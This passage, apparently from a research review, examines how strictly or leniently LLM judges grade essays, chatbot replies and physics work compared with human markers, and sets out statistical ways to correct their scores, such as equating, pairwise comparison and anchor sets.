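But a pull toward the middle of the scale doesn't explain the low marks. It would raise marks on the weakest group of essays, yet Gemini was 0.59 levels too strict there and Jev was 1.02. On the strongest group, Gemini was 1.09 levels too strict and Jev was 1.63. The judges also used the bottom of the scale. Only one of the 1,548 human labels is a 1, while Gemini gave that mark 30 times and Luna gave it 376 times.

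Luna and Gemini erred mostly by marking too low overall. Adding one level to every mark would raise Luna's exact matches from 14.1% to 46.8% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 59.6%, although Rao and Callison-Burch chose this adjustment using the same essays they tested it on. The human raters and the Decider did best with no adjustment.

### Judges that mark higher than people

*Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that several LLM judges were more generous than teachers. In the study, 37 teachers marked 20 stories by German pupils in Years 7 and 8. Three to seven teachers marked each story on ten criteria, from 1 to 6. The judges' prompt gave the writer's age as 13 but explained only the lowest and highest marks. Each judge marked every story ten times, and the table shows the averages.

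| Criterion | Teachers | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.65 | 4.34 | 4.41 |
| Headline | 3.61 | 4.40 | 4.96 |
| Plot logic | 3.93 | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Expression and sentence structure | 3.74 | 4.01 | 4.11 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.43 | 3.35 | 2.91 |

Both models gave higher marks than the teachers for the story, but their marks for language were much closer to the teachers'. On spelling, o1-preview marked half a point lower than the teachers, but with only 20 stories that difference could be chance. An average over all the criteria would hide the contrast between story and language.

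Of these models, all now old, Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest marks, with an overall average of 4.60. Llama 3 70B's average of 3.55 was closest to the teachers', but its marks had almost no correlation with theirs (0.09), so the close average doesn't show that it graded accurately.

LLM judges can also mark university work more generously than people do. *AI and human scoring for postgraduate writing* (Han and Zheng, 2026) compared four human raters with AutoMarkGPT, a customised version of ChatGPT-4.0, on 97 postgraduate assignments. AutoMarkGPT's scores were generally higher and more consistent than the human raters' scores, though they fluctuated mildly over time. The human raters varied partly because they interpreted the rubric differently and had different professional backgrounds, so how lenient an LLM judge looks depends on which people it is compared with.

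In Rilke and Sliwka (2026), *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, GPT-5-mini rated the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. The prompt gave only each executive's name and company, and asked the model to rate their performance in 2024 from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). About 60% got a 3, and almost nobody got a 1.

Since there is no correct rating for a chief executive, Rilke and Sliwka also had GPT-5-mini place each one in a fifth of the group. By definition, 20% belong in the bottom fifth, but the model put only 0.2% there and 3.4% in the fifth above it. The average rating was 3.57, whereas a correct sorting would average 3. Rating five executives at a time raised the share in the bottom fifth to only 0.8%.

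GPT-5-mini also rated job applications that another run of the model had been asked to write at five levels of quality. When it rated them one at a time on the ordinary scale, it gave most of the weakest applications a 2 or a 3. These scores may be partly fair, because a model asked for a bad application may write a passable one. When it sorted the applications into fifths, five at a time, it put about 20% in each.

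The model's leniency nearly disappeared when it had performance figures to use. In the last of the three experiments, workers had typed out words from hard-to-read images. The model saw a worker's result on one page out of ten, together with the average and spread of all workers' results. It showed no leniency when asked to sort the workers into fifths.

Human raters in the typing experiment saw the same information as GPT-5-mini. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave about 10 points more when their rating decided the worker's bonus, while the model's ratings didn't change. According to Rilke and Sliwka's fitted lines, a worker whose sampled page was average would get about 42 from the model and 52 from a person deciding a bonus. The model would look ten points stricter, although its ratings were closer to the workers' true performance.

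Some LLM judges are neither clearly strict nor clearly lenient. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonia's exams, reports that LLM scores were about as accurate and consistent as human scores and always stayed within the human range. It also recommends that people remain responsible for the final grade.

### The model, the rubric and the work

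The model matters, because Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points on the same essays with the same prompt. In that audit, differences between judges' averages accounted for 16.7% of the variation in the Brazilian marks, compared with 56.7% for differences between essays on the same topic.

The rubric also affects how strict a judge is. Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges re-mark some of the Brazilian essays, giving one overall mark out of 1,000 instead of five separate marks. This made some judges stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, or roughly 140 points.

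Rewording a rubric can change which judges are strictest. Sunkavalli compared the judges' order of strictness before and after paraphrasing the rubric, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 for the Portuguese rubric but only 0.56 for the English one.

The effect of the kind of work is harder to isolate. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly lenient on the Brazilian essays and strict on the English ones, but the two collections also differ in language, rubric, students and human markers. Similarly, GPT-5-mini was generous to chief executives, but *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that it mostly marked below people on one set of English school essays.

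How strictly a judge marks may depend more on the criterion than on whether the writer is a learner or a professional. On the German school stories, the same models were generous about plot but not about spelling, so judges aren't always strict with learners. A severity figure is therefore safe to use only for the model version, rubric and kind of work that produced it.

### Standards that the rubric leaves out

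Human raters often know things that the rubric doesn't state. ELLIPSE's five grammar levels describe errors "throughout", "many" errors, "some" errors, "minimal" errors and "few or no errors", but the rubric doesn't say how many errors count as "some". Raters who have trained on learners' essays know what is normal for such writers, while a judge without that experience may compare the essays with fluent English. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompt may have encouraged this comparison by describing level 5 as "native-like facility".

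In one example, both human raters scored an essay's grammar at level 2, while all five judges scored it at level 1. Gemini's output cited errors in almost every clause. That fits "throughout", but "many" could describe the same essay, and the rubric gives no cutoff between the two.

The judges did much better on cohesion than on grammar. The levels for cohesion mention things a reader can point to, such as transitional words. On cohesion, the judges matched the label on 36% to 45% of essays, compared with 45% for a human rater. On grammar, they matched it on 0.4% to 19%, compared with 50% for a human rater. This supports the explanation, but cohesion and grammar also differ in other ways.

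Comparing two chat collections holds more constant, because the criterion for whether a reply is engaging is worded the same for both. On Topical-Chat, where people gave the top level in 34.7% of ratings, the three LLM judges and Jev marked 0.01 to 0.31 levels lower than people did. On PersonaChat, where people gave it in 59.4%, they marked 0.73 to 1.03 levels lower. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters judged each reply against others in the same collection, which the models weren't given. But a judge that tended to avoid giving the top level would produce the same pattern.

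Rao and Callison-Burch inferred these unstated standards from the judges' errors and ran no experiment to confirm them. Mathew and colleagues ran a partial test, in which they told six GPT and Llama models the students' school grade or showed them two essays with human marks. Either change sometimes brought the scores slightly closer to the human ones, but not consistently across models and essays. Two examples may be too few to convey a standard. In the clock-drawing study, GPT-5 gave the best drawings full marks much more often when it was shown 30 scored examples.

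The Decider's scores count against this explanation. It was given the same ELLIPSE criteria as the other judges, with no examples, and its scores were close to the human raters'. It may have learned a suitable standard during training, but none of its listed training sources mentions ELLIPSE, and Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for the result.

### Taking the rubric at its word

A judge can also mark lower than people because it applies the top level of a rubric more literally. The top level in the judges' rubric for the factual accuracy of answers to Reddit questions was "entirely accurate". People gave that level to 50 of 120 answers, while Jev gave it to 12 of 118.

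One answer received the top label even though it falsely said that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of the three human raters called it entirely accurate, while all five judges called it partially accurate. The judges followed the rubric better than the people did here, but their lower marks still add to their measured severity.

If judges mark low because they read literally, they should sometimes be more lenient than people, and they are. Under one yes-or-no criterion, chat replies are graded on whether they are understandable, which is defined as separate from whether they are well formed. Raters still failed replies that contradicted themselves, such as one whose writer says they don't watch a show "but" don't really watch it. No judge failed more than about a third of the 23 replies that people failed, which a general habit of marking low can't explain.

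The evidence is still indirect. The company behind Jev warns that the model may read a criterion's scope and negations too literally, but the LLM judges had instructions to attend to both and still marked low. Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same rubric to untrained people. If these people marked as low as the models, the cause would be the text or the lack of training; otherwise, it would be the models.

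The simpler explanation, that LLM judges avoid giving top marks, can't be true of all of them. In the study of 13 scales, GPT-5-mini gave most of its own answers the maximum on the 0–5 scale. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges also sometimes gave the top level for coherence to assistant replies that people had put one level lower. Judges may still avoid top marks on certain criteria, but Rao and Callison-Burch's data can't separate this from literal reading.

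### Penalties for small errors

Mathew and colleagues suggest that LLM judges lower scores for small language mistakes that people overlook. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout on 5,269 essays, then read some of those where human and model scores differed most. Many essays with the highest human mark contained spelling or grammar mistakes, and the models often criticised the mistakes and gave a lower score. An automatic checker found at least one mistake in every essay with the highest human mark.

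This shows that people tolerate some mistakes, but not that mistakes caused the models' lower scores. People gave these essays the maximum score, so a model that disagrees can only score them lower. Some of the mistakes the checker flagged may also not be real, because two of the three essay sets contain placeholders such as "@PERSON1" instead of names. Mathew and colleagues say that existing collections of essays can't settle the question. One test would be to correct the mistakes in half of the essays, change nothing else, and have people and models mark both versions.

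Their analysis of the models' comments gives the idea only mixed support. They trained a small program to predict each model's score from the praise and criticism in its comments, then measured how much each kind of remark contributed to the prediction. On one set of essays, criticism of spelling, grammar and punctuation contributed most for GPT-3.5. Praise for the essay's ideas contributed most for GPT-4.1, and criticism of style did for GPT-5 mini, closely followed by praise for ideas. If the comments reflect how the models reached their scores, the two newer models don't seem to have marked mainly by counting mistakes.

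Small errors may well explain part of the severity on ELLIPSE, where the LLM judges were strictest on grammar. But the same judges were also 0.77 to 1.19 levels too strict on vocabulary. For chatbot conversations, all the judges were far stricter than people on depth, which has little to do with spelling.

### Habits learned in training

The judges may also share a standard learned in training. On ELLIPSE, the average kappa was 0.38 among the three LLM judges and Jev, but 0.18 between them and the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that on the 84 graded judgments where Jev was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent of Jev's.

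The models may agree with each other because they learned similar standards from similar training text, or because they all took the same rubric literally. Some of their "wrong" answers may also be reasonable, since the human raters disagreed on most of the 84 judgments that had several raters.

The training explanation is also too flexible as it stands, because it has been offered for both high and low marks. Rilke and Sliwka use it to explain why GPT-5-mini was lenient with chief executives. They reason that people tend to write kindly about performance and leaders, and that the model learned to do the same. Rao and Callison-Burch mention shared training as a possible reason for low marks. Both could be right about their own material, but neither team tested the idea, and the explanation still needs to predict whether marks will be high or low.

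The differences between versions suggest that learning from human writing doesn't by itself determine how strictly a model marks. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 come from the same company and presumably learned from much of the same text, yet their average marks on the Brazilian essays were 133 points apart. Later training or the software that runs the models could explain the gap. Sato and colleagues compared base and tuned models on other tasks. The same comparison on human-marked essays could show whether tuning makes judges stricter.

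## Correcting the numbers

Each way of correcting an LLM judge's scores fixes some faults and leaves others. Averaging the possible scores separates pieces of work that would otherwise tie, but it doesn't make a strict judge more lenient. Human-marked examples can correct the strictness, but they can't move up an essay that the judge ranked too low.

| Correction | Ties and bunching | Severity | Compression | Wrong order |
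|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted scores | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Mostly leaves |
| Pairwise comparison | Reduces | Needs human marks | Needs human marks | Can improve |
| Adding a constant | Leaves | Corrects | Leaves | Leaves |
| Linear equating | Leaves | Corrects | Corrects | Leaves |
| Averaging repeated calls | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces random errors only |

### Averaging the possible scores

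Licht and colleagues write the probability-weighted average of the possible scores as

$$s = \frac{1}{p_S}\sum_{y \in S} P(y)\,y$$

Here $S$ is the set of scores on the scale, and $p_S$ is their total probability. Dividing by $p_S$ corrects for any probability the model gave to tokens that aren't scores. In the earlier four-number example, this average was 7.52 and 8.13 for two texts that both got an 8.

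Wang and colleagues compared the average with the most likely score on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of chatbot replies with one labelled as better. The judges scored every reply separately from 1 to 9. They earned a full point for scoring the better reply higher and half a point for a tie. The table shows the percentage of available points earned.

| Judge | Likeliest score, no explanation | Average, no explanation | Likeliest score, explanation first | Average, explanation first |
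|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Across all the tests, including pairwise ones, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. In the table, it gained 4 to 9 points when the judge gave only a score, but less than 4 when the judge wrote an explanation first, because the explanation had largely determined the score. These models are old, and many current models reason before they answer, so averaging probably helps current models less.

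Open models often give high, tied scores when used as judges. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score replies to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent judges gave a reply their usual score only 70% to 80% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the worse reply in each pair an average score between 7 and 8.

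The table shows how often two of the judges agreed with GPT-4's choice of the better reply:

| Judge and scale | Better reply higher | Tie | Worse reply higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The 10-point scale halved InternLM's ties, but its wrong answers rose as much as its right ones, which is no better than breaking those ties at random. For Llama, about 70% of the drop in ties went to right answers.

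Girrbach and colleagues then tried three ways to get a finer score from inside the model. The first was the probability-weighted average. The second was the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether the reply was good. The third was a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The first two raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary 1-to-10 scores with ties broken at random. Those two failed with Prometheus because it didn't follow the new prompts, but the classifier still worked.

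The benefit was smaller when Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores with ratings from people or GPT-4. For the strongest judges, the averages and the ordinary 1-to-10 scores both correlated with those ratings at close to 0.6. The "yes" probabilities correlated less well, because most of them were close to 0 or 1. Averaging therefore helps most in choosing between similar pieces of work.

Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, doesn't make a strict judge less strict. If all the probability sits two points too low, so does the average. Averaging may also narrow the range of scores slightly, since the average reaches the top score of 9 only if the judge gives 9 all of its probability.

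Averaging also helps little when a judge is as confident in its scores as Llama-3.3-70B. In Licht and colleagues' test on campaign advertisements, the averaged scores of Llama and Qwen-2.5-72B ranked the texts about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. But Llama's typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Qwen, because Llama's scores still clustered around a few values.

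To calculate the average, the user needs the probability of every score. Anyone who runs an open model can read these directly, but commercial services provide few or none. OpenAI's service gave Licht and colleagues only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and at least one of the nine scores was missing for more than 90% of texts. The missing scores were unlikely, so leaving them out should change the average little. If a service provides no probabilities, the user can average many sampled scores instead. Licht and colleagues used a 1–9 scale because some models split two-digit scores into two tokens.

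### Turning comparisons into a scale

Pairwise comparison avoids preferred numbers altogether, because the judge never gives a number. The usual way to turn its choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece of work $i$ a score $z_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}}$$

The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If essay A beats essay B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is about 1.1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, C's score is another 1.1 lower, and the model predicts that A will beat C in 90% of comparisons. A program finds the scores that make the judge's actual choices most likely.

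A 55% preference is weaker evidence than a 95% one, although both count as a win. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" version of the model that uses the judge's probabilities instead of its choices.

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, since adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. *OSCAR* (2026), which ranks six chatbots from 1,689 human votes, makes the scores sum to zero, but that total is arbitrary. The scores therefore show which of two essays is better and by how much, but not whether either deserves to pass. The model also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices.

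The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of calls. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, which takes 9,900 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, compared with 100 calls for direct scores. A sample of pairs is usually enough. With 20 comparisons per essay, 100 essays need 1,000 pairs. When Licht and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in one collection, the results hardly changed.

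They also tested whether the extra calls improved the measurements. Comparisons gave better measurements than the model's most likely direct scores, but mostly not better than its probability-weighted scores. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B with five examples in the prompt. The texts were survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements and statements by members of Congress in hearings.

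| Quality measured | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Typical error, weighted scores | Typical error, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The weighted scores ranked the texts better on all three tasks, but the comparisons came closer to the human values on two. The human values were also calculated from comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry model, and this may have given the comparison method an advantage in typical error.

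More capable judges may benefit more from comparing replies than weaker judges do. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it chose between two replies and 88.0% with weighted direct scores. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with weighted direct scores, at 79.3% against 74.2%. Both models are much weaker than current ones, so GPT-4o's results are probably the better guide to current judges.

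### Comparative judgment in schools

The largest use of this method in education is by No More Marking, a British firm that has run human comparative judgment for schools since 2017 and added LLM judges in 2025. A school that wants to run its own assessments pays £500 a year for 500 pieces of writing and £10 for each further 100, according to the firm's *AI Custom Tasks*. Because the firm sells the method, its results need independent confirmation.

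No More Marking first tried having LLMs mark writing directly, but stopped because the models made large, inexplicable errors. By early 2026 it had used LLMs to compare nearly half a million pieces of writing by students aged 5 to 16, according to its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). It recommends that LLMs make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%, so that a teacher sees each piece twice. That implies about 20 comparisons per piece.

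No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the LLM-based scores agreed with 83% of them. Half of the disagreements involved essays no more than 15 points apart on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. Only 324 decisions involved a gap of more than 80 points. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) puts agreement between two people at about 85%.

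These two percentages are less comparable than they look. The company builds the LLM scale from many judgments, then checks it against single human decisions. The scale therefore has less random error than one teacher's choice, and if it measured the same qualities, it should agree with a teacher more often than another teacher would. Agreement also depends on how far apart the essays are in quality, so it would be lower in a class where everyone writes about equally well.

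The company's own staff attribute all the very large disagreements they have found to human mistakes, such as a misplaced click or a dislike of bad handwriting. They also found a weakness in the step before judging, where a model types out the handwriting. The model sometimes improves the text as it copies, so the judge compares a better text than the student wrote.

The results of comparisons still have to be converted into marks. In No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a service for mock GCSE English exams, teachers mark a small sample using the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the LLM results. A program then fits the comparison scale to their marks, for instance on a range from 0 to 40. If a teacher's mark is far from the LLM's, a senior marker can overrule the result. The firm tried this with 14 schools in the summer of 2026 and planned a larger trial with 50 in November.

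### Fitting scores to an anchor set

A user can adjust direct scores in the same way with an anchor set, a sample of work that people have already marked. The simplest method is to shift every score by the same amount. If the judge averages 6.5 on the anchor set and the human markers average 6.0, the user subtracts half a point from every score. This corrects for how strict or lenient the judge is on average, but the scores remain compressed into too narrow a range.

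Linear equating also corrects the spread. It gives each piece of work the human mark that lies the same number of standard deviations from the human average as the judge's mark lies from the judge's average. With judge mark $x$, equated mark $y$, averages $m$ and standard deviations $s$, this means

$$\frac{y-m_{\text{human}}}{s_{\text{human}}}=\frac{x-m_{\text{judge}}}{s_{\text{judge}}}$$

and therefore

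$$y=m_{\text{human}}+\frac{s_{\text{human}}}{s_{\text{judge}}}\,(x-m_{\text{judge}})$$

Suppose the judge's marks have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the human marks have a standard deviation of 1.6. A 7.3 from the judge is one standard deviation above its average. One standard deviation above the human average is 6.0 + 1.6, so the equated mark is 7.6. In the same way, a 5.7 becomes 4.4.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), every LLM's scores had a higher average and a smaller spread than the human reviewers' scores in every funding call. Linear equating would correct both differences.

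But equating can't correct the order of the essays, because it converts scores along a rising straight line, which keeps them in the same order. Suppose the judge gives 7.3 to a weak essay and 6.9 to a better one. Equating turns these into 7.6 and 6.8, so the weak essay still scores higher and the gap has doubled.

A poor judge can look accurate if its average score matches the human average. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), adding marked examples to the prompt moved the judges' average essay mark toward the human one, but the agreement between their rankings and the human ranking remained indistinguishable from zero.

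Ranking the work more accurately requires new information about it. Corsi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mizumoto and Eguchi in which GPT scores for English learners' essays had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.39. Combining the scores with linguistic measurements of the essays raised the kappa to 0.62.

### The right spread or the smallest error

When a judge ranks work poorly, stretching its marks to match the human spread can make them less accurate. Suppose the correlation with human marks in the example above is 0.5. Subtracting half a point from every mark leaves a typical error of 1.4 points, while linear equating leaves 1.6, because stretching the marks doubles the judge's mistakes along with the real differences. In this example, linear equating gives the smaller error only if the correlation is above 0.75.

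The straight line with the smallest squared error comes from regression, which multiplies the ratio of the spreads by the correlation $r$:

$$y=m_{\text{human}}+r\,\frac{s_{\text{human}}}{s_{\text{judge}}}\,(x-m_{\text{judge}})$$

With a correlation of 0.5, regression turns a 7.3 into 6.8, whereas linear equating turns it into 7.6. Regression pulls marks toward the average, as an unsure grader should, so they have only half the spread of human marks. It gives the best guess for each essay, but linear equating is better for keeping the share of very high and very low marks close to the human one.

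Sunkavalli tested several adjustments on the Brazilian essays, which are marked out of 1,000. Each of the 200 runs drew anchor essays at random, adjusted each judge's marks, and measured the error on 400 other essays. The table shows the typical error with 100 anchor essays, averaged over the 12 judges.

| Adjustment | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Adding a constant | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
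| Equipercentile equating | 178 |

Equipercentile equating replaces each of the judge's marks with the human mark at the same percentile, so the corrected marks match the whole human distribution, not just its average and spread. Sunkavalli attributes the method's larger error to overfitting to chance patterns in the anchor set.

There may be a simpler explanation. What Sunkavalli calls linear equating was probably regression, which would make its marks only about half as spread out as the human ones. The judges' correlations with the human marks averaged about 0.52, and the human marks had a standard deviation of about 180. With those figures, any adjustment that restores the full human spread should leave a typical error of about 177, and regression should leave about 154. These almost exactly match the results for equipercentile and linear equating, respectively.

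Even after adjustment, the judges were not accurate enough for pass-or-fail decisions. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Amazon Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. Without adjustment, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After adjustment with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still got 26% of essays wrong. These percentages were the same whether the adjustment added a constant or used linear equating. Some of these errors may be the human markers' mistakes.

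### How many anchors, and how sure the correction is

Ten anchors seem to work almost as well as 100, but relying on so few is riskier. When Sunkavalli added a constant, the typical error was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The judge's errors on single essays varied by roughly 160 points, so a constant based on 10 essays is uncertain by about 160/√10, or 50 points. With 100 essays, the uncertainty is 16 points.

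A 50-point mistake adds little to the error on one essay, where other errors are much larger. But it applies to every essay, so it can shift a whole year group across a pass mark. Using the scores for pass rates or comparisons between schools therefore requires more anchors than the typical error suggests.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a way to estimate a grader's effect together with its uncertainty. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In their basic model, each piece of work has a position $\phi$ on a hidden continuous scale, and cutpoints $c_j$ divide that scale into the scores from 1 to 10:

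$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score}\le j)}{P(\text{score}>j)}=c_j-\phi,\qquad \phi=\beta_0+\beta_1X$$

$X$ is +1 when an LLM gave the score and −1 when a person did, so the difference between the two graders is $2\beta_1$. If that difference is −1 and a person has a 50% chance of giving a piece of work 6 or less, the LLM has a 73% chance of doing so. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 9 to 10 can be harder than the step from 5 to 6.

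The method is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for the difference instead of one number. If the range lies entirely below zero, there is good evidence that the LLM is stricter. If it lies entirely between −0.18 and 0.18, the user can treat the two graders as equivalent in practice, because a difference that small would turn a 50% chance into at most 54.5%. If the range is wide and fits neither case, the user needs more human marks.

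The same model can estimate several effects at once. Adding the identity of the system that wrote each answer shows whether a judge is harsh in general or only to certain systems, and whether it favours its own answers. Adding answer length shows whether the judge gives longer answers higher scores. With more than two graders, the model can estimate how strict each one is and how much human graders differ from LLM graders as a group.

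Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated grades, so their examples show how it works, not how any real judge behaves. A single grader effect captures only severity. To detect compression, the user has to let that effect vary with the quality of the work. The results are on the hidden scale, so the user must convert them back into marks before correcting anything.

### Averaging repeated calls

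Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces random variation between calls, but little else. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found standard deviations of about 43 points between repeated calls on the same essay, 64 points between the judges' average marks, and 59 points from judges disagreeing about particular essays. Averaging three calls reduces the 43 points to 25 and leaves the other two figures unchanged.

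One call was already fairly stable. Sunkavalli measured stability as

$$\phi(k)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of calls, $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variation between essays and $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variation between calls. (This $\phi$ has nothing to do with the one in the grader model.) Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one call and the other three with two. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature of 0.7, so setting it to 0 achieves part of the same effect for free.

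The marks were stable but not accurate. Even with three calls averaged, the best judge had a larger typical error than a second trained rater on three of the four English sets. On one of those sets, marked from 1 to 6, the judge's typical error was 0.85 points and the rater's was 0.63.

No More Marking says that repeating judgments removes both inconsistent and biased decisions. Sunkavalli's results support the claim about inconsistency more than the claim about bias. Repetition can cancel an accidental choice, and swapping the order of a pair can cancel a preference for the first essay. But if a model always prefers longer essays, repeating the judgment won't remove that preference. Averaging judgments from different models can reduce the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share.

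Extra calls may be more useful for reducing the halo effect, in which one impression affects the marks on every criterion. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges mark 125 essays, with a separate call for each of the five criteria. The part of the correlation between criteria that essay quality didn't explain fell from a median of 0.31 to 0.16, and fell for five of the six judges.

### Detecting a change of version

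Every adjustment to an anchor set belongs to one version of a model, and an update can make it wrong overnight. The check that Sunkavalli recommends is to keep a fixed set of essays, have the old and new versions mark them, and test whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average change in mark, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes, and $m$ is the number of essays. Because both versions mark the same essays, differences in essay quality cancel out.

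With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. It would easily detect the 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, but the 19-point drop from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 needs about 100 essays. Even if the individual changes had a standard deviation of only 47 points, the smallest in the study, $t$ would be about 1.8 with 20 essays, just short of the usual threshold, and 4.0 with 100.

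Watching kappa instead of the average mark also works, but less well. With 20 essays, it detected the large Sonnet change 77% of the time, and it doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

Correcting the change requires human marks, although the test does not. When Sunkavalli fitted each Sonnet version to 100 human-marked essays, the false 133-point decline shrank to 0.1 points on average, and in 95% of trials the remaining error was within 13 points. The old version's marks are also worth saving, because the provider may withdraw the model before anyone can run the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the audit.

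## Where the scores are most reliable

LLM judges grade best when the mark depends on something they can check in the work, such as a number, a labelled axis or a required fact. Even then, the judge needs the right standard to check against, and the human marks must be consistent enough to show whether it graded well.

### Physics questions, essays and plots

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a Durham University study from March 2026, revised in September, compares LLM grading across three kinds of physics work. The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, and they returned marks without explanations.

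The structured questions came in two sets. The first had 771 questions from Durham's exams. The university keeps the solutions private, so the models marked these answers without them. The second had 1,151 questions from school exams and textbooks, which the models marked three times, once with no solution, once with the correct solution and once with a deliberately false one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all the answers, so the results may not carry over fully to students' work.

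There were 55 essay scripts, each with five short essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The models marked them with no guidance, with the course's marking guidance, and with that guidance plus five marked scripts as examples. The plots were 1,400 graphs from 100 sets of programming coursework. Only GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini marked the plots, because the other models could not accept images.

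The table gives the errors for the five models' average mark, except for the plots, where it gives the range of errors across the three models.

| Work and condition | Average error, % of available marks | Rank correlation with people, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions, no solution | 21.6 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution | 12.7 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
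| School and textbook questions, correct solution | 8.3 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| School and textbook questions, false solution | 31.6 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Essays, no guidance | 13.4 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Essays, marking guidance | 12.9 | −0.10 to 0.05 |
| Essays, guidance and marked examples | 3.2 | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| Plots | 6.0 to 10.1 | 0.84 to 0.91 |

On the school and textbook questions, Claude did best with the correct solution, with an error of 6.5% of the available marks. The human markers' error was 5.1%, but that understates their true error, because the reference was the majority vote of the same three markers.

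On the essays, no model's order matched the human order better than chance. The five human markers hardly agreed with one another either, and the average rank correlation between two of them was 0.05. The average of five such markers has a reliability of only about 0.15, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at about 0.4. These essays therefore can't show whether LLMs are good at marking essays.

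A small error can be misleading. When the models were given marked examples, their combined mark was off by 3.2 points, less than half the average gap of 6.8 points between two human markers. But the spread and reliability of the human marks imply that a judge that gave every script the average mark would have been off by only about 2.3 points.

Rank agreement was strongest for the plots, and Gemini's average error of 4.2 marks out of 70 was within the range for pairs of human markers (2.4 to 5.2). Some of the coursework was AI-generated, and people gave it an average of 40.7 marks, compared with 64.3 for the students' work. A judge could rank the submissions fairly well just by telling these two groups apart, which may explain part of the rank agreement.

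### Marking against a false solution

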